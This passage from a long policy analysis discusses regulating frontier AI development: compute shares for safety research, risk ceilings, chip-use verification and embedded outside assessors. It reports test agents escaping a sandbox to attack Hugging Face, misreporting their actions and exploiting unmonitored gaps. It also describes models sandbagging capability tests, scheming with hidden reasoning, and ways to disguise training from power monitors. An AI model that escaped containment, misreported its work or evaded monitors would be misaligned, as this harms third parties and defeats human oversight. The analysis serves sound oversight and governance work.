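In this example, a fifth of the safety work leaks, which removes a third of the delay. The rule also weakens as compute grows. If compute doubles every six months, the developer will again have 50,000 chips for capability research after about 20 months. AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to measure the capability of each developer's models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares as it learns how fast the models are improving.

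Outside auditors with extensive access to the company would check how it used its chips. A developer could try to disguise research as work for customers. For example, a friendly customer could use the model to generate training data and sell the data back, or the developer could train on records of its customers' conversations. AI Futures Project would ban both. A developer might also make its models underperform in capability tests to avoid tighter limits. Testers could train the model further on research tasks to see whether hidden ability emerges. They could also have AI systems search the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

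Even honest mistakes by auditors matter when the research share is so small. If 5% of the chips they accept as serving customers are actually used for research, the developer gains 3,500 extra research chips, putting it 70% over the limit.

The 70% minimum would require a large change from at least one company. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from Anthropic's share-sale filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The rest includes free users, who might also count as outside customers. Anthropic says that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, so customers could probably use many more chips. Under the minimum, they would get more use of existing models but wait longer for better ones. Anthropic also warns in the filing that it could be left with infrastructure poorly suited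 to its needs if those needs change.

A government could instead move chips from serving customers to safety research, leaving capability research unchanged. In Gan's scenario, a plan of this kind that does most of its safety work early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, but no capability is delayed. The returns diminish, however, since raising the safety share from 5% to 25% makes knowledge grow only 62% faster.

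### Telling safety research from capability research

Much research advances both safety and capabilities. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully can make it safer and also easier to sell, and a tool for finding the cause of a model's mistakes can help engineers build a more capable model. The developer also knows far more about the work than a regulator does and has a reason to label as much of it as possible as safety research.

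AI Futures Project would avoid this problem by requiring developers to publish the work. An auditor would then check only whether the work had been published, and would not have to judge its purpose. A developer that used these chips for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the results with every competitor, so it would gain no lead.

A developer will not want to use its production code and best algorithms in experiments it must publish, so safety researchers might end up studying systems unlike the ones that matter. AI Futures Project would therefore begin with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went to capability research. Developers would publish all results, and all code apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions, and the auditors would see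 everything and ensure that any capability progress was made public. The minimum would rise to perhaps 25% once the arrangement was producing safety progress without too much capability progress. An alternative version keeps the research private and has auditors estimate how much the developer gains from any capability findings.

Publishing findings removes a developer's advantage over its rivals but does not undo the progress. Suppose three developers of equal size each publish findings worth 5,000 chips of capability research, with no overlap. Each can then draw on 15,000 chips' worth of published work in addition to its own 5,000 research chips. By the same arrival formula, the takeoff period would last about 23 months, less than six months longer than at full speed. This is an extreme case because real findings would overlap. Even so, a government would need to measure the leak across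 the industry as well as within each company.

Gan also finds that the most useful thing to know before fixing the shares is whether safety work advances capability (the leak). Gan tested rules with constant shares against 13 possible versions of how safety research works. In the ten versions without the leak, a rule chosen in advance came within 0.28 percentage points of the best rule a fully informed regulator could have picked from the same set. At the 11.5% budget, the leak could raise this shortfall to 5.9 points, because a regulator that knew about it would have required more safety work. Learning whether safety research was weak did not reduce that shortfall. This is a good argument for the pilot that AI Futures Project recommends, with a safety minimum of between 5% and 20%.

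### Only older models may do research

A ban on using new models in AI research is meant to slow the feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. In AI Futures Project's example, a developer could use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The developer could still train and sell newer models, so the public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers did. The wait would also delay a model's first chance to sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. In November, Anthropic adopted a much shorter voluntary version, with a 14-day wait.

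Auditors would have to review records of what models did inside the company and decide which tasks counted as AI research. AI Futures Project thinks this would be feasible with some practice. Developers could cheat most easily through exemptions. Ideally, they could use their newest models for testing, safety research and monitoring, but they could then disguise capability work as one of these. Without exemptions, safety researchers would also lose access to the newest models. The law would also need to define when training finishes, or a developer could keep improving a model that had already passed the age limit.

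The rule slows research most when progress is fastest. Gan's formula for research productivity implies that switching to nine-month-old models would cut research speed by about a third in month nine of the full-speed takeoff period, and by about 85% in month 18. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate its own development could therefore accept the rule as a precaution, since it would hardly slow developers if their doubts were correct. But nine months may be too short to achieve much. In Gan's scenario, delaying development by a year requires a 21-month limit.

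Such late delay also adds risk, because developers spend the extra months with the most dangerous models in use. If safety research achieved nothing, Gan's 21-month limit would raise the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, compared with 5.4 points for minimum shares that caused the same one-year delay.

### A ceiling on assessed risk

Compute and model age measure danger only indirectly. AI Futures Project's ideal rule, if a government could run it well, would limit the danger itself. Several outside organisations with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a company's planned operations over a stated period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and compare the result with a legal ceiling such as 1% a month. To get below the ceiling, a company could choose any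 mix of slowing down, withdrawing suspect models, monitoring its systems more closely and switching to safer designs.

The 1% figure is based on the group's estimate of a 40% total risk of takeover under such a regime, with three frontier developers. If each developer runs a risk of h a month for n months, the chance of avoiding a takeover is (1 − h)^(3n), which must equal 0.6. AI Futures Project does not state n, but if n is 18, the length of its full-speed takeoff period, h is 0.94%, or roughly 1%.

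A ceiling that works will make the takeoff period longer than that. If the period lasts 30 months, three developers that each run a 1% risk every month will reach a total risk of 60%. To keep the total at 40%, each developer's risk would have to average about 0.57% a month. The 1% figure therefore fits the length of the period at full speed but is too high for the slower development the ceiling is meant to produce.

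It is also an average, and AI Futures Project would set the maximum higher because the early months are probably less dangerous. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months. Gan uses a ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each company, which permits full speed until month 13 and then requires developers to slow down. Even 1% is a very high risk by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure for each hour an aircraft flies.

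Companies would press the assessors to report low numbers, and nobody could check the estimates by counting how often takeovers happen, because even one would be unacceptable. If assessors therefore reported half the true risk, companies that appeared to be at 1% would really be at 2%, and the total risk over 18 months would be 66% rather than 42%. People could also disagree about what counts as a takeover. It might mean that a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre, or that a billion people are dead. The first definition is more useful because governments could still act at that point, but assessors may find it harder to agree on.

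The ceiling would not cover some dangers. Long-term safety research does little to lower next month's risk estimate, so a company might neglect it. Competitors might steal or copy a company's models and cause harm elsewhere, which an assessment of that company's own operations could easily miss. AI Futures Project accepts both objections and agrees that competent assessors would have to exist first. METR has already published a risk report on frontier developers, but it lacks the numerical estimates a ceiling would require.

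### Checking how developers use their chips

A government that regulates compute can act before a model is finished. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that regulators use training compute as a proxy for risk because they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Belfield describes 10^26 calculations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. A developer planning a larger training run would first notify the government. Later it might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptably low, and eventually might need approval to begin. Data centres would send auditors anonymised reports on how customers used their chips, and inspectors would check the reports against the machines. A company that refused to take part would lose the right to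 accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

This works because few companies can afford frontier training and the chips come from a handful of suppliers. It works less well if better algorithms produce the same capability with less compute, or if a developer can spread a training run over many small sites. A threshold for single training runs also doesn't limit the total amount of research. To enforce a halt or a minimum share, inspectors have to know what all the chips are being used for.

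*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a way to do this called compute accounting. The developer supplies a verified record of every job and shows that the jobs add up to the full capacity of its data centres, leaving no room for a forbidden training run. Our developer's 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors cannot verify 2% of these, the unverified hours equal 2,000 chips running all month, or 40% of the 5,000 chips that the minimum shares leave for capability research. The same gap would matter much less under a rule against very large training runs.

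Inspectors could use several kinds of evidence to fill in these accounts. Attested hardware uses a secret key stored on the chip to sign a record of the software the chip has run. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A network tap copies the data that passes between chips.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
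|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | That a violation took place, and what the work was for | Whether silence means that the company complied |
| Resident auditors | Whether the company's records, chips and staff tell a consistent story | Work or chips that the company keeps out of their sight |
| Attested hardware | Which software ran on a particular chip | What the work was for, and what other chips were doing |
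| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a recorded computation met a stated rule | Whether the records cover every chip |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | What the work was for, and any chips without a tap |
| Power meters | Whether chips are probably training a model or serving customers | What the training was for |

Methods that rely on people are the closest to ready. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rate whistleblower programmes as simple, with good precedents, but consider their effectiveness uncertain because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are. They also expect cheats to be able to get round the technical methods until research has advanced substantially. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise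 found that most methods needed years of further work, though inspectors with access to data centres could often do without them.

Both reports cover governments that are determined to deceive each other. A national regulator has an easier task, since it can send inspectors into a company's buildings and punish executives who lie. AI Futures Project thinks harsh penalties, interviews and whistleblower protection might together be enough to enforce the compute shares, although it would prefer to have resident auditors as well. It considers attested hardware and zero-knowledge proofs useful additions, and thinks companies or governments should fund them now.

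Some attested hardware already exists. Nvidia's chips can run approved code in a sealed area that keeps the data private. However, Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded state. An attacker who extracted a chip's secret key could forge its records. They thought one kind of secure add-on processor, which would check the work of existing chips, could be ready in less than two years.

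Network taps are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a device that records a cluster's traffic. The recordings would be raw evidence of how the chips were used, but inspectors would still need a way to tell from them whether the developer had complied. Baker and colleagues list that analysis as an unsolved problem.

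Power monitoring has produced the most concrete results. Chips that train a large model together alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm even as it drifts. In simulations of a data centre whose operator claimed to be serving customers, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate.

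They then tried eight ways of hiding the training. Only one defeated the detector, by varying the amount of work in each cycle to an extreme degree. It hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small experiments, this disguise also meant that a developer needed roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result. A meter can therefore increase the compute needed to cheat even when it does not catch every attempt. However, other work with a similar rhythm can trigger the detector, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre.

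Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a related method on a real chip. The monitor learned the chip's patterns of electric current during permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within customer service, usually after about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But it depended on recordings that contained only permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training. It showed no sign of a fault and still detected ordinary training. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the original recording closely. The test covered only one chip and a small model, and nobody tried to tailor the hidden training to evade the monitor.

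These meters could help to enforce a halt, when no chips should be training at all. But they cannot distinguish safety training from capability training, and nobody has shown that they can distinguish a 5% research share from a 10% one. In the simulated data centre, the suspect job used 90% of the computing power, and smaller training jobs ran in the background whether or not the developer was cheating. Enforcing minimum shares, or a ban on new models in research, still requires auditors who can read the company's records and question its staff.

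### Fixed limits or a risk ceiling?

Nobody knows how quickly safety research reduces danger. Gan points out that minimum shares fix the dates at which capabilities arrive, so the level of risk depends on how productive the research is, and that under a ceiling, which fixes the risk, the length of the delay depends on it instead. In Gan's scenario, both approaches cause a one-year delay if safety research is as productive as AI Futures Project's estimates imply. If it is half as productive, the delay is still one year with minimum shares but 25 months with a ceiling. At a quarter of the productivity, the ceiling causes a delay of 52 months.

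A government worried about foreign rivals might not accept such a wait. Gan therefore asks when it could promise both to keep to the ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. With every chip working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work would take 17.2 months. The government has 30 months, which is the 18-month takeoff period plus the permitted year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, 30 months would not be enough even with every chip working on safety.

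Gan also constructs a plan that keeps both promises. Developers spend a year on safety research alone, then follow their original development path with the help of extra chips they have acquired. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, and at that level it leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe. But customers receive nothing for 30 months. If the government could be sure that research was as productive as assumed, seven and a half months of safety research would be enough, and customers would lose about half of two years' services. Better evidence about safety research would therefore let the government promise a ceiling with a much smaller loss of services.

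The main argument for a ceiling is that it slows development most when the danger is greatest. AI Futures Project objects to a fixed research share because it adds most of its extra time early, while models are still relatively weak. A ceiling also rewards careful work, including safer designs that cost more to run, because a developer with lower assessed risk could advance faster in the race. Minimum compute shares slow all developers without giving them this incentive.

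But early delay also has advantages. Gan compared the rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, adjusting each rule to use the same one-year lead. Minimum shares reduced the probability of catastrophe in every case, by between 15 and 71 percentage points. The ceiling's effect ranged from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase. Late delay works well if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if the danger continues after the takeoff period. Otherwise, developers can spend the delay holding dangerous models without learning enough to offset the risk. So the choice depends partly on whether the most valuable safety research can be done now or has to wait for stronger models.

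Fixed limits are also harder to abuse for political ends than limits based on risk estimates. The same minimum shares apply to every company, and an inspector who ignores 10,000 hidden chips leaves evidence that a court can examine. Risk estimates depend on judgment, and AI Futures Project warns that it would be very hard to prove an assessor biased. A government could use inflated estimates to hold back a company it disliked, or low ones to help a favourite. Either would make rivals less confident that the rule bound everyone.

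A government that has to act soon would do better to start with minimum shares, even though they are hard to measure precisely. Assessors could begin by publishing risk estimates with no legal force. If separate teams with the same access to a company reached very different estimates, it would be premature to set a legal ceiling based on their average.

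## What does continuous monitoring find that a test before release misses?

To estimate a developer's risk, assessors need to examine more than its finished models. Most outside tests so far have covered a single model, remotely and shortly before release. In June 2026, for example, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its final form and in a version without its usual safeguards. METR could read the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI updated its answers to a METR questionnaire. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

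A test before release can show what a model is able to do, but it comes late, because developers use new models internally before releasing them. If they never release a model, the test never happens. The danger also depends on the developer's own controls. A model that can break into computers is less dangerous in a sealed test environment than on the company's main network, and a remote tester can't see where the developer runs it. OpenAI has said that a model's performance depends on its environment and the tools around it as well as on the model itself. Models may also behave differently when they can tell a test from ordinary use.

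Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that examining only the final version of a model will not be enough to detect scheming, in which the model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another aim. Warning signs can appear during training and vanish before the model is finished. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to any warning signs.

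Monitoring covers this earlier period. Inside the company, automated monitors track AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) and alert staff to suspicious activity. Outside assessors can check whether the monitors cover all the activity that matters, whether they detect harm, and whether anyone acts on the alerts.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of internal models in an environment that should have kept them off the open internet. The agents got out and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its August investigation, METR counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. According to OpenAI's report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers.

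A test before release could hardly have prevented this, because the attack happened during a test. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page includes an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol dated 9 July, two days before the attack began. Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. Such a comparison could not have revealed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, whichever models took part in the attack. The chip meters and compute records that inspectors might use to enforce a limit on pace would not have helped either, because safety tests are a legitimate use of a developer's chips.

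*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, identifies a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they did not run on the cybersecurity tests in which the attack began. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic goes unmonitored. Such a figure for total coverage can be accurate even when some of the most dangerous activity is unmonitored.

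Suppose a monitor catches 80% of harmful actions, about the rate Anthropic has reported for its own, and staff act in time on 90% of the alerts. Together they stop 72% of harmful actions. If five agents each try something harmful and their chances of being stopped are independent, all five succeed only 0.2% of the time. The chances were not independent at OpenAI, where hundreds of agents misbehaved at once but all were working in the same unmonitored tests, so their number did not make detection more likely.

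OpenAI's monitors might have raised an alert if they had been running, and an outside assessor might have noticed beforehand that they were not. METR had already found similar gaps at Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent three weeks in March 2026 testing the system that monitors internal agents. The system missed some kinds of agent activity entirely. Anthropic fixed one gap within 24 hours of learning about it. METR described another as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

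An assessor inside OpenAI could plausibly have found the gap before July, but this is far from certain, because what assessors find depends on where they look. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and that it had not noticed at first. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, the month after METR's visit. METR had examined only part of Anthropic's monitoring, and the breaches came from test environments that Anthropic had wrongly connected to the internet.

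Two outside safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack afterwards. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They could not question the model involved. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the records, and about 7% of the records the investigators reviewed contained actions that the agents had misreported. Charnock and colleagues argue that assessors who already work inside a company can investigate faster because they know its systems and already have contracts and permissions.

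### GovAI's design

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its embedded assessors must settle before they start. The table gives their answers.

| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What should assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment |
| How should they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
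| How long should they stay? | Continuously |
| When should extra reviews take place? | After serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should they agree beforehand? | Rights of access, security rules, the assessors' independence and their legal protection |
| What should the public learn? | Detailed findings, at least every quarter |
| Who should hear about serious concerns? | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or a similar body |

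The first of the three priority areas is the monitoring system. Assessors would run activity through it to see what it misses. They would also check how long alerts wait for a human to read them, a step Anthropic says it has not evaluated extensively. Delays matter because much monitoring happens after the event, so the harm may already be done when an alert arrives.

Security controls and permissions determine what an agent can reach if monitoring fails. Assessors would test whether agents can leave their sealed environments or obtain data and computing power that their tasks do not require. Charnock and colleagues know of no embedded assessment that has included such tests, and developers may be reluctant to show outsiders exactly how they contain their models.

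To assess alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, assessors would look for signs of misbehaviour during training and internal use. They would also ask themselves and the developer's technical staff whether current methods of preventing it will still work on the models expected in three, six and twelve months. If the staff expected a method to fail within six months and had no replacement, that would be a direct argument for slowing down, and a test of a finished model would not give this warning.

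Continuous access matters because developers change their models, tools and monitoring all the time. If assessors instead visited for three weeks each quarter, they would have about a one in four chance of being there during any part of a three-day attack like the one on Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic visits only as an interim measure. Other industries already have permanent inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each nuclear plant, and federal bank examiners are continuously present at the largest American banks.

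Developers could remove sensitive details from the quarterly reports, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. The assessors would have the final say over the text and would state whether any deletion affected their conclusions. Developers would then explain publicly how they plan to act on the recommendations and why they rejected any.

If the employee responsible for safety did not resolve a serious concern, the assessors could take it to the board or, at Anthropic, to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a government body for exceptional cases, but they expect this to be difficult while assessments remain voluntary. Without such a body, a board that wants to keep racing could do so despite the assessors' warning.

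### What the companies have accepted

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tried their most capable internal models and collected unpublished information about how the companies used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. The *Frontier Risk Report* came out in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. METR had identified the general danger, but the gap in OpenAI's monitoring remained.

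None of the four companies had a right to approve METR's text. METR states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except for removals noted in the report. Charnock and colleagues point out that some supporting context was missing and the gaps were unmarked.

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing a broader promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team has the power to check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee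 receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers internal use, which most earlier outside testing did not. But each company chooses its own auditor, and there is no common method of testing, so two companies could both claim to have passed an audit even if one was examined far more thoroughly. The four commitments also do not include publishing the results. The signatories agreed that turning these steps into law might make sense later, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

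On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors and linked the agreements to the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the assessors' tasks. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and its monitoring. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

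### Apollo's four claims

Charnock and colleagues would give assessors broad access and let them follow up on anything that looks wrong. Apollo instead starts from specific claims and asks whether the evidence supports them. Its team of six will spend four months examining four claims, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

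This gives the reader a clear answer to a specific question and shows the developer what evidence it must provide. It also shows how the claims depend on one another. For example, if models can hide the reasoning behind an attempt, finding no attempts in the records is weak evidence that none took place.

Even with perfect detection, a sample with no attempts at subversion doesn't rule out attempts in the unread records. If assessors read n randomly chosen records and find no attempts, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 records, that is one in 1,000, so a company whose agents produced a million records a month could still have up to 1,000 attempts among them. Assessors can reduce this uncertainty by searching the riskiest activity first, but only if they know which activity that is.

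The design's main weakness is that it can miss problems nobody thought to write down. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI and Apollo had agreed on the claims in June, an assessor could have spent months on them without asking whether the monitors ran during cybersecurity tests. Apollo calls the pilot a first step towards broader access.

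### How close is this to an employee's access?

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the November programme falls far short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

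Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An employee can therefore still tell Apollo about an unmonitored system, but must be willing to do so through a channel OpenAI controls.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz shares the criticism but welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks their investigations are valuable. He thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, though, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

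An earlier exercise at OpenAI suggests that deeper access is feasible. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each placed one researcher inside the company to test its monitoring. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story, reports that they found several new weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from it and had not verified the company's statement that it had fixed the faults in its production safeguards.

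### What the law requires

California's SB 53 already requires frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months by default, which is partly why Charnock and colleagues chose quarterly reports. But the company carries out the assessment itself, so the state may not learn of a danger the company has missed.

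SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, generally allows 72 hours instead of 15 days. These deadlines start only when the developer knows about the incident. California also defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer could dispute whether an attack like the one on Hugging Face qualifies.

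The European Union has stronger powers of inspection. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require access to the source code. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents. Companies that sign the Act's code of practice also agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models.

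But the Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful how far the Commission could investigate an accident in an internal test of an unreleased model. The Commission can also inspect when it has a reason to, whereas an embedded assessor is there before anyone suspects a problem. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. These audits are more regular, but they can easily miss a model that a company trains, uses internally and replaces within the year.

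### Secrets, staff time and false reassurance

An assessor with broad access will learn things that competitors would pay to know, some of them by accident. Companies have told Reuters that they worry about evaluators carrying secrets to rivals. At OpenAI, staff accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. Charnock and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor, like the one some American bank examiners must observe before working for a bank they supervised. With such limits, an assessor might pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

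The work takes a lot of money and skilled staff time. The Hugging Face investigation covered about 1,300 records of agents' work and 1.2 million messages between the agents. METR and Redwood had to hand much of the analysis to AI systems, which were often unreliable, and the AI analysis alone cost about $400,000. Few organisations have the necessary skills, so assessors who move into one company may have to stop testing models elsewhere. The developer's engineers, lawyers and security staff also have to spend time supporting the assessors.

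Admitting assessors also creates legal risk for a company, because a court may order it to hand over their findings, as a federal court did with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing them. A law that required every frontier developer to admit assessors would remove that advantage.

Weak monitoring can be worse than none if people trust it too much. People can't tell what assessors found from a bare announcement that they visited a company, and even a favourable report may cover only one training run or one part of the monitoring system. Staff may speak less freely in front of assessors, or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. A government that takes an audit as proof of safety might let a company give its agents more freedom than the evidence justifies.

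### What happens to the incentive to rush?

Monitoring raises the chance that someone notices carelessness, and a developer that is caught can face legal action. In November California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control, citing 80 incidents including the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that expects assessors to find and publish its failures has more reason to prevent them. But it can satisfy the assessors by working more carefully without slowing down.

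Suppose monitoring makes carelessness too risky for a developer in the prisoner's dilemma, and the extra care needed to rush safely lowers its payoff by 1. Rushing then brings 11 instead of 12 if the rival waits, and 4 instead of 5 if the rival rushes. Waiting brings only 10 and 2, so the developer will still rush, but more carefully. As with a fine, the reduction would have to exceed 3 to make waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. Some care does take time, for example when engineers must clear an alert before training can continue, but neither the accord nor OpenAI's agreements set a minimum delay.

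Monitoring could even speed up development. OpenAI reported that the Hugging Face incident brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". An assessor who had found the gap in June might have prevented both the attack on Hugging Face and the delay at OpenAI. That outcome would have been better, but development would also have been faster, which fits Gan's prediction that audits will not slow the race. Reuters reports that AI companies, experts and the Trump administration have all promoted outside evaluation as a way to advance safely without slowing down.

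The effect could be different if assessors also checked how fast developers were moving, because developers in the assurance game will wait once they can see that their rivals are waiting. Charnock and colleagues list this as a future use of embedded assessments, which could check compliance with limits on training compute or on the use of AI in AI research. OpenAI has given its four assessors tasks that concern alignment and safeguards, so Anthropic may learn little from their reports about whether OpenAI is keeping to a slower schedule.

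The timing of reports would also matter. If a developer broke a limit just after one quarterly report and nobody revealed it until the next, it could build a hidden lead of up to three months. By Gan's formula for the contest, that lead would raise its chance of winning the prize from 33% to 38.5% against two rivals that were otherwise level with it. An assessor allowed to report a breach within a week would almost eliminate the lead.

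## How would mandatory staged release work, and would it slow development?

Embedded assessors can warn that a model is dangerous, but the developer still decides when to release it. Mandatory staged release would give a regulator a say at each step from internal use to general release. The table shows one possible design, which combines what developers did voluntarily in 2026 with tests that Anthropic has proposed.

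| Stage | Who can use the model | Evidence needed to enter the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff, a few at first | Tests for sabotage, escape and hidden abilities, and working monitors |
| Outside testing | Government or licensed evaluators | The developer's own results, and secure arrangements for sharing the model |
| Vetted users | Organisations with a defensive or scientific need | The evaluators' findings, and proof that each user can protect its access |
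| General release | Paying customers and the public | Safeguards that withstand attack, and a record of what went wrong in the previous stage |

A regulator would also need the power to move a model back a stage if new evidence appeared. American legislators have been wary of giving regulators strong powers over developers. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of legislation up to June 2026, the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

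### Three voluntary cases

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It announced the model in February but published only a version about a twelfth of the full size, because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had published a replica. The nine months gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, but nobody can tell whether the wait prevented any harm.

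Anthropic had more specific grounds for restricting Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In the model's system card, a safety report, Anthropic said the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This ability could help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

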